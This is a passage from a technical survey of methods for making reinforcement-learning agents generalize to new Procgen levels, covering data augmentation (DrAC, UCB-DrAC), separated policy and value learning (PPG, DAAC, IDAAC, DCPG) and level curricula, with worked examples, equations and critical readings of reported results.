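In the pit example, if the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the two actions on the original image and 0.7 and 0.3 on the recoloured one, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09. If the value function predicts a return of 6 for the original and 5 for the recoloured image, the squared difference is 1. Raileanu and colleagues tried six values of the weight α_r between 0.0001 and 1 and chose 0.1, which makes the total penalty 0.1 × (0.09 + 1), or about 0.11.

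The program treats the network's outputs for the original image as fixed targets and backpropagates only through its outputs for the altered one. This moves the network's response to the recoloured pit towards its response to the original pit. Raileanu and colleagues found that fixing the targets made training more stable.

The DrAC paper tested whether the faulty ratio matters in practice by comparing RAD and DrAC in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot with grayscale and random convolution. RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat it. This fits the paper's argument but doesn't isolate the ratio's effect. DrAC's main objective trains on unaltered images, whereas RAD's policy never trains on one, and that difference alone could explain a good part of the result. Team Gamma's need to leave some images unaltered in the competition is consistent with either explanation.

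### Picking a transformation with a bandit

No transformation was best everywhere, and the right one was hard to guess from the look of a game. Ninja and Jumper seem similar, yet colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. UCB-DrAC therefore chooses among eight transformations during training. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like a gambler deciding which of eight slot machines to play next with no knowledge of their payouts. Before each update *t* it picks

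$$f_t=\arg\max_{f}\left[Q_t(f)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}\right]$$

*N*(*f*) is the number of times the program has chosen transformation *f*. *Q*(*f*) is the agent's average return after recent updates that used *f*. The square root is a bonus for transformations the program has rarely tried. The rule is called upper confidence bound (UCB).

Suppose that after 1,000 updates, crop has been used 900 times with an average return of 8.00, and flip has been used 10 times with an average of 7.95. With *c* at 0.1, the bonus is about 0.01 for crop and 0.08 for flip, so UCB-DrAC picks flip next. If flip had been used 50 times, its bonus would be 0.04 and UCB-DrAC would pick crop. Unlike a standard bandit, which averages over the whole history, UCB-DrAC averages only the last ten results for each transformation, because the agent keeps improving and old returns soon become misleading.

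The bandit makes about 1,500 such choices in 25 million steps. In Dodgeball it soon settled on crop. In Ninja, where the transformations had similar effects early on, it took 15 million steps to settle on colour jitter. The returns that guide its choices come only from training levels.

Raileanu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways to find an augmentation. RL2-DrAC trains a separate network with memory to pick the transformation. Meta-DrAC learns the weights of a small convolutional layer that alters the images, instead of choosing from a fixed set of transformations.

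### The comparison on 16 games

The main experiment used the standard easy-mode protocol for generalization, with ten runs per method. The scores in this table are averages over the 16 games, with PPO at 100:

| Method | How it works | Training, mean | Test, mean | Test, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No augmentation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UCB-DrAC | Both losses, bandit picks | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |
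| DrAC (best) | Both losses, best transformation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 |
| Crop-DrAC | Both losses, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 | 114.0 |
| RAD (best) | No extra losses, best transformation for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| PLR | Replays levels with the most left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| DrA (best) | Policy loss only | 117.7 | 126.6 | 110.8 |
| UCB-RAD | No extra losses, bandit picks | 104.8 | 125.9 | 103.0 |
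| DrC (best) | Value loss only | 108.2 | 115.4 | 110.6 |
| Mixreg | Trains on blends of images | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| RL2-DrAC | Both losses, network picks | 95.0 | 105.3 | 99.1 |
| Rand-DrAC | Both losses, random picks | 99.5 | 103.4 | 102.4 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limits the information the network keeps and adds noise selectively | 103.4 | 102.9 | 86.2 |
| Meta-DrAC | Both losses, learned alteration | 100.1 | 101.2 | 101.7 |
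| Rand-FM | Random convolution with a loss on the network's features | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |

Most of the gain comes from cropping. RAD with the best transformation for each game reaches 131.3 without any change to PPO, and DrAC's two extra losses add 6.8 points. The reported standard deviations for these methods are between 8 and 11 points. If they describe variation across the ten runs, the 6.8-point lead is about one and a half standard errors, and UCB-DrAC's 1.6-point lead over DrAC is too small to distinguish from noise. The losses make a larger difference when a bandit chooses the transformation, where UCB-DrAC scores 139.7 and UCB-RAD scores 125.9. The bandit must try poor transformations to find the good ones, and poor transformations do less harm in DrAC.

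The policy loss alone worked better than the value loss alone, and using both worked best. Choosing transformations at random removed nearly all the benefit, so variety in itself did not help these agents.

The version of RAD in this table is also stronger than the original. Raileanu and colleagues replaced its crop with one that pads the 64 × 64 image by 12 pixels on each side and then cuts out a 64 × 64 patch, which shifts the picture by up to 12 pixels. The new crop worked much better on Procgen.

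For the rows marked "best", Raileanu and colleagues picked the best of eight transformations for each game by its score on the test levels, which is information an agent shouldn't have. The highest of eight noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the figures for DrAC, RAD, DrA and DrC are somewhat too high. The rows for UCB-DrAC and Crop-DrAC avoid this problem and are more trustworthy. Crop was the best transformation in nine games according to the paper's list (eight according to its text), colour jitter in three, random convolution in two, and flip and rotate in one each. In BossFight, flip was the best transformation, but DrAC with flips still scored slightly lower than plain PPO on the test levels (7.5 against 7.7).

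The table can't show the generalization gap because Raileanu and colleagues divided each training score by PPO's training score and each test score by PPO's test score. PPO therefore gets 100 in both columns however much it overfits. UCB-DrAC gets 118.9 on training levels and 139.7 on test levels, although its agents don't do better on new levels than on the ones they trained on. On BigFish, for example, PPO's raw scores averaged 8.9 on training levels and 4.0 on test levels, while UCB-DrAC's averaged 13.2 and 9.7. The gap was 4.9 for PPO and 3.5 for UCB-DrAC, but UCB-DrAC's normalized scores are 148 for training and 243 for test.

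The per-game scores allow a rough estimate of the real gap. As normalized returns on OpenAI's scale, the averages over the 16 games come out as follows:

| Method | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| RAD (best) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| DrAC (best) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Augmentation therefore raised the test score by about 0.1 and closed between a fifth and a third of the gap. RAD has the smallest gap and DrAC the best test score, so the two measures can rank methods differently. The estimate uses 1.7 for PPO's test score in Dodgeball instead of the 11.7 in Raileanu and colleagues' table, which is almost certainly a misprint because their reported averages only come out right with 1.7. A later audit, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), examines how much any such gap also depends on the evaluation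 code.

Dividing by PPO's score also gives heavy weight to games in which PPO scores very low. Based on the per-game scores, BigFish and Dodgeball account for more than half of UCB-DrAC's mean gain. In Dodgeball, UCB-DrAC scored 4.7 to PPO's 1.7, which counts as a 176% improvement although the maximum score is 19. The median gain of 18.5% describes a typical game better than the mean.

IBAC-SNI's mean of 102.9 depends on Heist, where it scored about four times as high as PPO. Without Heist, its mean is about 83. The Heist score is hard to believe because the agents averaged 9.8 out of 10 on new levels and only 4.8 on the levels they had trained on. In Maze, they averaged 10.0 on new levels and 8.2 on training levels. Training and test levels come from the same generator, so agents shouldn't do twice as well on unfamiliar ones, and an error in the evaluation or the table seems more likely.

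Raileanu and colleagues also tuned the baselines less than DrAC. They ran Rand-FM and IBAC-SNI with the settings that had worked best in CoinRun, but searched for DrAC's settings on Procgen and do not mention using a separate set of levels for that search. They ran PPO with OpenAI's default settings, which MSRL had greatly improved on in the competition.

Raileanu and colleagues also tested whether agents still relied on the background. They took images from training levels, swapped the background for one from another Procgen game, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. On a scale where 0 means no change, PPO scored 0.25, RAD 0.19 and UCB-DrAC 0.16. The agents trained with augmentation depended less on the background but still depended on it. The next year, the same question led to adversarial training, which aims for this kind of invariance without altering the images.

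### Transformations that break the task

RAD and DrAC both assume that transforming an image doesn't change the correct action. Flipping the image horizontally breaks this assumption in Maze. Suppose the cheese is to the left of the mouse and the agent correctly presses left. In the mirror image the cheese is on the right, but the stored action is still left, so RAD trains the policy to walk away from the cheese. DrAC has the same problem because it trains the policy to give both images the same action probabilities. A correct flip would also have to swap the left and right actions.

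Rotation has the same fault in most games. It performed best only in CaveFlyer, perhaps because the ship there turns and flies along its own axis, so the correct buttons stay the same when the whole picture turns.

Colour carries information in some games too. In Heist, converting the image to grayscale can make two different locks look alike. Crops can remove important parts of the screen, such as the corner where Heist displays the player's keys, though crop still performed best in that game. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with visual changes in a platform game, includes images in which a random crop has removed the player. Crops and shifts also distort the apparent distance to cliffs and obstacles, which makes it hard to time a jump.

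Augmentations that change colour or position do not produce new layouts. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) compared DrAC with a network that contains a shortest-path solver. The network uses the image to estimate a penalty for entering each square, and the solver finds the route with the lowest total penalty. In hard-mode Maze, this network solved nearly 80% of the test levels after training on 100 levels. Neither PPO nor DrAC reached that figure after training on 1,000, even though Vlastelica and colleagues tried every transformation with DrAC and reported the best result.

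The comparison favours the solver, because that network learned from expert demonstrations and had the game's grid structure built in. In a version of Leaper adapted to a grid, DrAC solved more levels. Still, the Maze result agrees with Raileanu and colleagues' own scores, where UCB-DrAC raised the test score only from 5.7 to 6.3.

### Augmentation in work of 2025 and 2026

The problem with PPO's ratio has also appeared in robotics. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) used PPO to improve vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on large pretrained networks for images and text. They blended training images with random photographs and varied which part of the agent received the altered images. On tasks with unfamiliar visual conditions, π0.5 had a success rate of 73.9% without augmentation, 81.7% when only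 the value function received altered images, 4.3% when only the policy did, and 0.1% when both did. The success rate of a second model, GR00T N1.5, also collapsed whenever its policy received altered images.

Grooten and Vanschoren think that the altered images made PPO clip too large a share of its updates, as in the example of the pit. They ran each setting only once, but a fall from 73.9% to 0.1% is too large to be noise. Their advice to augment only the value function seems to conflict with the Procgen ablation, in which the policy loss helped more, but the methods differ. Grooten and Vanschoren fed altered images straight into PPO's objective, as RAD does and DrAC never does.

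Researchers still disagree about whether combining augmentations helps. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) reports that agents trained with one kind of augmentation remain brittle to other changes in the scene, and that combining augmentations reduces the problem. Grooten and Vanschoren found that, for both of their models, combining blending and shifting did worse than using the better of the two alone.

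A more basic challenge comes from Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, a paper that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They imagine that an image results from separate underlying factors, some relevant to the task (call these *D*), such as the position of a robot's leg, and some irrelevant (*E*), such as the colour of the sky. The network compresses the image into a list of internal numbers *z*. Their theorem considers a network whose estimates of the value of actions are optimal and unaffected by the irrelevant factors. For every internal number *z_k*, the estimates ŝ of the factors must satisfy

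$$\text{cov}(\hat{s}_i,\hat{s}_j\mid z_k)=0\quad\text{for all } s_i\in D,\ s_j\in E$$

According to the theorem, if augmentation succeeds, no internal number in the network mixes a relevant factor with an irrelevant one. The network either keeps them in separate numbers or discards the irrelevant factors entirely. Batra and Sukhatme call this weak disentanglement because it separates the two groups without separating the factors within each group. The theorem doesn't show that training with altered images will succeed.

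They point out that for augmentation to make a network ignore a factor, the training images have to cover the ways that factor can vary, and the number of combinations multiplies with each new factor. Their own method, ALDA, uses no altered images. It trains the network to represent each factor with its own number, which can take only a fixed set of learned values. When a new scene produces an unfamiliar value, such as one for a strange background colour, the network replaces it with the nearest familiar value and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

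On four simulated robot tasks with changed colours, shaking cameras and video backgrounds, ALDA beat every rival except SVEA, which overlays training images with pictures from a large photo collection. Batra and Sukhatme object that such overlays probably put the test scenes inside the range of the training images, so a good score may not show that the agent can handle something new. The same doubt applies to RAD's recoloured CoinRun, because both the training alterations and the test changed colours. It applies less to the standard Procgen test, whose new levels also have new layouts. Batra and Sukhatme did not run ALDA on Procgen. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations, and reports similar gains under changes of lighting, background and camera position.

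## Separating policy and value learning, 2020–2021

Another group of methods changes how the network learns from images, rather than changing the images themselves as data augmentation does. These methods began with the practical question of whether PPO's policy and value function should share a network.

In the usual Procgen agent, one IMPALA network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and two small output layers (heads) take those features as input. One head gives the action probabilities and the other predicts the return. The agent uses its value function only during training, to estimate advantages. But the losses of both heads update the shared network, so the value function also affects the features the policy uses.

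Sharing a network with the value function helps the policy because the policy's own learning signal is noisy, and in a game with a single reward, such as Maze, most moves carry little information about which actions are good. The value function has a target for every frame, and training on these targets teaches the network to recognize goals, walls and enemies. The policy can then use the same features.

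Sharing also has two drawbacks. The training program must weight the two errors against each other, and with any weight, an update that improves one output may make the other worse. Both outputs must also learn from the same data with the same number of passes over it, although one might benefit from more passes.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that PPO's training performance on Procgen was much worse when the policy and value function used fully separate networks than when they shared one. In many games, the agents with separate networks made no visible progress.

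### Phasic Policy Gradient, step by step

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) keeps separate policy and value networks but periodically transfers what the value function has learned to the policy network. The policy network has an extra head that predicts the return. PPG uses this prediction only to train the policy network's features, not to compute advantages.

Training alternates between two phases. The policy phase repeats these steps 32 times:

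1. The agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 parallel copies of the game, and the program computes an advantage and a value target for every state.
2. The policy network makes one pass over this data with PPO's usual clipped objective and entropy bonus.
3. The value network makes one pass over the same data to reduce its squared prediction error.
4. The program stores the states and their value targets in a buffer.

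The auxiliary phase then uses the whole buffer, about 2.1 million states. The program first records the action probabilities that the current policy gives in every stored state. It then makes six passes over the buffer, and in each pass it trains the policy network to minimize a joint loss:

$$L^{\text{joint}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t)-\hat{V}_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]+\beta_{\text{clone}}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\text{KL}\left[\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\right]\right]$$

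The first term is the error of the extra value head, and reducing it makes the policy network learn features that predict return. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded policy and the current one. DrAC used this divergence to keep the policy the same across altered images, while PPG uses it to preserve the policy as the network's features change. The constant β_clone is 1. During the same passes, the separate value network gets further training on its own error.

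If the recorded policy jumps at the edge of a pit with probability 0.5, and an auxiliary update would raise this to 0.6, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. An error of 0.2 in the predicted return adds about the same amount to the loss, since half of 0.2 squared is 0.02. PPG scales rewards so that returns have a variance of about 1, so 0.2 is a modest error. The network can therefore change the policy slightly if this makes its return predictions noticeably better, but a large change incurs a large penalty.

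Over a run of 100 million steps, the program goes through the auxiliary phase only about 48 times.

### Gains over PPO and the ablations

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with OpenAI's PPO on all 16 games, with three runs each. They had tuned PPO's settings, including its number of passes and the relative weight of the two errors. PPG learned significantly faster in nearly every game, using the same hyperparameters throughout. The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so the overall gain is hard to state as a single number.

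Their ablations changed one setting at a time and explain a good deal about PPO as well as PPG.

PPO did best with three passes over each batch. PPG can vary the number of policy passes separately from the number of value function passes, and there a single policy pass was almost always best or close to it. PPO therefore seems to need the extra passes to train its value function enough. Cobbe and colleagues add that this result depends on a well-chosen learning rate, since more policy passes would help if the rate were very low.

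"Phasic Policy Gradient" varied the number of auxiliary passes from one to nine. More passes generally helped, with the benefit tapering off around six. Extra passes can improve the policy's features, and they can also make the value network more accurate, which makes the advantages less noisy. On Procgen the better features seemed to matter more. Performance was only slightly worse when the value network was trained for more passes in the policy phase and not at all in the auxiliary phase.

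Performance suffered when the auxiliary phase came too often. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy despite the divergence penalty.

PPG uses two networks, so it needs about twice as many weights as PPO. A smaller variant uses one network and lets the value function's error change the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. This variant did almost as well as the full version, which suggests that the timing of the value updates matters more than having two networks.

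They also replaced PPO's clip with a fixed penalty on the divergence between the old and new policies, and the results were remarkably similar.

Cobbe and colleagues trained and scored their agents on the full range of levels, the protocol for measuring sample efficiency, so their experiments didn't measure a generalization gap. The first evidence for PPG on a small training set came from the 2020 competition, where several teams built on it. Mohanty and colleagues describe an improvement by team Gamma. PPG keeps the value targets fixed during the auxiliary phase, although the oldest date from 31 policy updates earlier. Gamma recalculated the targets for the whole buffer with the latest value function, which sped up learning.

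### Why predicting value may require memorizing levels

Cobbe and colleagues had worried that the policy and value objectives interfere with each other in a shared network. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued that even without interference, the value function needs information that is bad for the policy, because predicting the return often requires knowing which level the agent is in.

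Their example comes from Ninja, where the goal is always somewhere to the right and gives a reward of 10. Two training levels open on almost the same scene, with the ninja, the bombs and the platform in the same arrangement. Only the colours and background patterns differ. The right action in both is to move right. But the first level is short and the second is long, and a PPO agent finishes them in 24 and 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two opening screens are

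$$10\times0.999^{24}\approx9.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad10\times0.999^{50}\approx9.51$$

The screen shows only the start of the level, so the network cannot determine the correct value from the arrangement of objects. But the first level happens to have a black background and the second a blue one, so the network can reduce its error by associating black with a higher value than blue. This association holds only for these two levels, but a policy that shares the network then uses features that depend on it.

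The values differ by only 0.25, so a network that predicted 9.64 for both would be off by about 0.12 each time. Length alone therefore creates little pressure to memorize, but difficulty creates much more. If an agent solves one level nine times in ten and another only half the time, the values are near 9 and 5, and opening screens that again look the same apart from their colours don't show which level is harder. Raileanu and Fergus mention difficulty too, but their main example and their second method both concern length.

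They tested the argument in several ways. In single episodes of CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper, the values predicted by PPO and PPG agents trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly towards the end of the level, as the true value does. These predictions seemed to reflect how many steps remained, although the screen didn't show it. A PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels generalized better, and its predictions had no such trend. Its predictions also varied less between the opening screens of different levels.

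The third piece of evidence is weaker. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that, in most games, agents with a larger value error at the end of training did better on new levels. In ordinary reinforcement learning on a single environment, a larger value error usually goes with worse performance. But adding levels makes values harder to predict and also improves generalization, so value error and performance on new levels would rise together even if the value error had no effect on the policy.

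### DAAC: predicting the advantage instead

If the value function's errors harm the policy network, but the policy signal alone is too weak to train it, the network needs another training signal. Raileanu and Fergus proposed having it predict the advantage.

In the Ninja example, standing still for one step delays the reward by one step. This lowers the discounted return by about 0.0098 in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one, so the advantage of standing still is nearly the same in both. An advantage compares actions within the same state, so most of the difference in value between levels cancels out.

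Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic or DAAC, uses two networks. The value network learns to predict the return and has no effect on the policy network's weights. The policy network has one head for the action probabilities and another that predicts the advantage of an action, and it maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}=J_\pi+0.01\,S-0.25\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[(A_\theta-\hat{A})^2\right]$$

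The first term is PPO's clipped objective, and *S* is the entropy bonus. The last term is the squared error of the advantage head, whose prediction is A_θ. The target Â for that head comes from the value network's predictions:

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V_\phi(s_{k+1})-V_\phi(s_k)$$

Each δ is a one-step estimate of the advantage, and the sum gives later estimates less weight. With λ at 0.95, an estimate 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as the current one.

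DAAC makes one pass over each batch for the policy and nine for the value network, consistent with PPG's finding that data can be reused much more when training the value function than when training the policy.

Raileanu and Fergus compared DAAC with two ablations. The first kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. The second added an advantage head to PPO's shared network. DAAC did better than both on most games, on training and test levels, with five runs each. The first ablation is more informative because it differs from DAAC only in what the extra head predicts. Its result supports the idea that the value is the wrong thing for the policy network to learn. Raileanu and Fergus admit that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting the advantage helps.

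### IDAAC: an adversary that guesses the order of frames

The second algorithm, Invariant DAAC (IDAAC), is designed to remove information about the remaining length of a level from the policy network's features. Raileanu and Fergus reasoned that if the number of remaining steps can be predicted from the features, so can the order of two frames from an episode. So they trained the policy network to produce features from which that order is hard to predict.

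A small second network, the discriminator *D*, receives the features *f* of two frames from the same episode and outputs the probability that the first one it was given came earlier. If frame *i* really came before frame *j*, its loss is

$$L_D=-\log D(f_i,f_j)-\log\left[1-D(f_j,f_i)\right]$$

Raileanu and Fergus print the second term of the discriminator loss with the features in the same order as the first. This is presumably a mistake, because the discriminator would then minimize its loss by always outputting 0.5.

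The policy network gets the opposite task. Its loss is smallest when the discriminator can't decide:

$$L_E=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log D(f_i,f_j)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[1-D(f_i,f_j)\right]$$

If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to one order, this loss is about 1.20. If it assigns a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69, the lowest possible. The discriminator and the policy network train in turns. As the discriminator gets better at finding traces of the order in the features, the policy network learns to remove them. The weight of this loss on Procgen is only 0.001, and the loss doesn't apply to the separate value network, which can therefore keep using the length of the level.

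IDAAC encourages invariance without altering images. It specifies one kind of information that the features shouldn't contain, whereas DrAC needs someone to list the changes that shouldn't matter, such as colour shifts. Raileanu and Fergus expect IDAAC's constraint to help most when the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach, and plays levels of varying lengths. In other games, the constraint may remove information that the agent needs, a problem that later work on memory and exploration found with invariance in general.

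### Results on training and test levels

Raileanu and Fergus used the easy-mode protocol for generalization, with ten runs per method. The first two number columns in the table give the averages they report, scaled so that PPO scores 100. The other columns convert their per-game scores to OpenAI's normalized return and average over the 16 games to show the gap. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded averages.

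| Method | Training, PPO = 100 | Test, PPO = 100 | Training, normalized | Test, normalized | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

All three methods that separate policy and value learning beat UCB-DrAC on new levels without altering any images. Raileanu and Fergus write that DAAC and IDAAC outperform every baseline on both training and test levels, but PPG's training score is clearly the highest. PPG also has the widest gap between training and test scores, wider than PPO's. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's argument, because PPG's auxiliary phase still trains the policy network to predict values.

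In Maze, however, DAAC's gap was smaller than PPO's only because DAAC scored lower on the training levels, 6.6 against 9.1. Both methods scored 5.5 on new levels.

The adversary adds little, as IDAAC leads DAAC by 1.4 points on a measure with a standard deviation of about 6 across runs. Dividing the per-game scores by PPO's also gives slightly different averages, about 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC, so differences of a few points mean little in either direction.

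PPG's test score may be too low. In Climber, its agents averaged 10.2 on training levels but only 2.8 on new ones, half of PPO's 5.6. A later rerun by another group gave 8.1 instead of 2.8, which would raise PPG's normalized test score to 0.48, the same as DAAC's. The comparison also favoured DAAC because Raileanu and Fergus tuned its settings on Procgen but ran PPG with its published settings, which came from a different protocol with four times as many steps.

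Raileanu and Fergus also checked whether the features depended less on the background. They took 1,000 frames from training levels of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, swapped in ten other backgrounds for each, and measured how much the agents' features changed. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. They note that this second measure is imperfect, because several buttons can do the same thing. Still, there is no direct evidence that DAAC's policy ignores the background better, and the claim rests mainly on its test scores.

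Outside Procgen, DAAC and IDAAC beat PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC on three simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with different background videos in training and testing.

### Evidence on what separate networks learn

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared PPO's shared network with DAAC's separate ones on Procgen, using only ten training levels per game. It measured each network's update dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the network's outputs move as it learns from different frames. A high number suggests that learning about one frame carries over little to others, as in a network that memorizes. DAAC's policy network, which is not trained on the value function's errors, had a significantly lower update dimension than PPO's network early in training in several games, including BigFish, Heist and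 Miner. DAAC's value network had a markedly higher update dimension than the other networks in every game, at least early on. These results support the view that value learning is the part of training that encourages memorization.

Separating the networks doubles the number of weights, which could also explain some of the gains. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on Procgen by making a shared PPO network larger. A separated version still beat a shared one with four times as many weights. This is hard to reconcile with Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, in which PPO with separate networks barely learned in many games. The two teams' settings may have suited separate networks to different degrees. The 2025 paper also found that separate actor and critic networks specialize and represent different information. This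 matters for goal misgeneralization, because the actor and critic may rely on different proxies.

### Delayed value updates

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) agreed that value networks memorize. But they argued that regularizing the value network matters more than separating it from the policy network, since even a separate value network memorizes when it trains on many levels with few frames from each.

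Their measure is stiffness, which compares the weight changes that two different states call for:

$$\rho(s,s')=\frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\|g(s)\|\,\|g(s')\|}$$

Here *g*(*s*) is the gradient of the value error in state *s*, so the stiffness is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two states. At 1, the same update direction reduces the error in both states. Near 0, an update that corrects one state has little effect on the other, and below 0, it makes the other worse. Moon and colleagues trained PPG agents on up to 200 levels and found that the stiffness of the value network fell as the number of levels increased.

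This appears to conflict with Raileanu and Fergus, who found that more levels led to less memorization. The different ranges may explain the conflict: Raileanu and Fergus compared 200 levels with 10,000, while Moon and colleagues used at most 200. Adding a few levels to a very small set gives the network more separate things to memorize and fewer frames of each. At 10,000 levels, memorizing each one may no longer be practical. Neither group tested the whole range with the other's measure, so this explanation remains a guess.

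Moon and colleagues next tried restraining PPG's value network in two ways. They either lowered its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, which gives distant rewards less weight, or penalized large predictions. Both methods improved training and test scores on average. In BigFish, however, the predicted values levelled off too early and stayed below the true ones, so a permanent restraint eventually stops the network from learning accurate values.

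Their own algorithm, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient or DCPG, makes the restraint temporary. It goes back to one shared network and uses PPG's two phases. During the policy phase, only the policy learns, and a penalty holds the value predictions where they were before the phase:

$$C_V=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[(V_{\text{now}}(s)-V_{\text{before}}(s))^2\right]$$

During the auxiliary phase, the value function learns from the whole buffer while a divergence penalty keeps the policy from changing much. The value function is therefore updated rarely, and always on a large and varied set of frames. Because the policy improves before the value function catches up, the value predictions are too low early in training and approach the true values later. DCPG's value function also had higher stiffness than PPG's.

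A second version, DDCPG, also trains a discriminator on the game's dynamics. Given a state, an action and a next state, the discriminator learns to distinguish real transitions from fakes made by replacing either the next state or the action with another from the buffer. The fakes with replaced actions keep it from relying only on whether the two states look similar.

Moon and colleagues also reran the earlier methods ten times each under the same protocol. The table compares the test scores from these runs with those Raileanu and Fergus had reported a year earlier.

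| Method | Raileanu and Fergus, PPO = 100 | Moon and colleagues, PPO = 100 | Moon and colleagues, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.33 |
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 120.7 | 0.35 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 130.0 | 0.42 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 136.7 | 0.41 |
| PPG | 152.2 | 160.3 | 0.49 |
| DCPG | – | 184.5 | 0.51 |
| DDCPG | – | 202.2 | 0.56 |

Moon and colleagues' results reverse the order of DAAC and PPG. They explain in a footnote that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, while they used one setting throughout. Raileanu and Fergus, however, write that they chose the best settings overall and used those for their reported results. Plunder accounts for about 18 of the 26 points DAAC lost, with its score in that game falling from 20.7 in the original paper to 5.6 in the later one. Different settings could explain so large a gap in one game, but the gap doesn't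 show which account is right. The disagreement leaves the claim that the advantage is a better target than the value with weaker support than the original results suggested.

DCPG's lead over PPG also depends on how scores are averaged. About 22 points of its 24-point lead come from BigFish and Dodgeball, the two games that also inflated UCB-DrAC's average. On OpenAI's scale, DCPG scores 0.51 and PPG 0.49, while DDCPG has a clearer lead at 0.56. Moon and colleagues report that their methods' improvements are statistically significant on normalized scores too, so the gain from the delay alone seems to be real but small in most games.

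In an ablation to find where the gain comes from, DCPG used an extra value network, trained as heavily as PPG's, to compute the advantages, and the delayed value function only shaped features. This version did better than PPG on the four games shown. Since the advantages came from the same kind of network as in PPG, the improvement must come from better features. So the value function can help the policy generalize, provided it learns slowly and from a lot of data. This conclusion is milder than that of Raileanu and Fergus, who kept the value function's errors out of the policy network altogether.

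### Adding a level curriculum to PPG

Prioritized level replay (PLR) has the agent revisit training levels more often when the value function's errors on them are larger, on the assumption that it has more left to learn there. PLR raised PPO's test score by 30% in Moon and colleagues' comparison. Since PLR changes only the choice of levels and PPG changes only the updates, combining them might add their gains.

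Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, a software library for such curricula, tested this on ten Procgen games with five runs each. With PPG's default settings, PLR did worse than picking levels uniformly at random. When the value function was trained for three passes over each batch instead of one, PLR matched random picking. With PPO on the same games, PLR was the only curriculum they tried that beat random picking.

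The result suggests that PLR and PPG solve overlapping problems. PLR also uses the value function to score levels, and PPG's single value pass in the policy phase may plausibly leave those scores too inaccurate, which would explain why extra passes helped. Either way, a method's gain over PPO doesn't show how much it will improve a stronger algorithm.

Researchers still build on PPG, though its scores vary between implementations. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests PPG agents whose networks represent images in a curved space. Its unmodified PPG agents, run with the default settings of a public code library, averaged 26.2 on BigFish's training levels and 5.5 on Leaper's, whereas Raileanu and Fergus had measured 19.9 and 9.3.

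### Masking attention, 2026

IDAAC, DrAC and many similar methods try to remove irrelevant information before the policy uses it. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that the part of the network that removes the information in these methods is also trained on the training levels, so it may fail on new ones. For example, an encoder that hides the background in 200 training levels may not hide it in a new level.

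The problem is clearest in input masking, where a small network dims some of the image's pixels before the policy receives them. Whether it dims a given pixel depends on the whole image, so an unfamiliar background can disrupt the mask.

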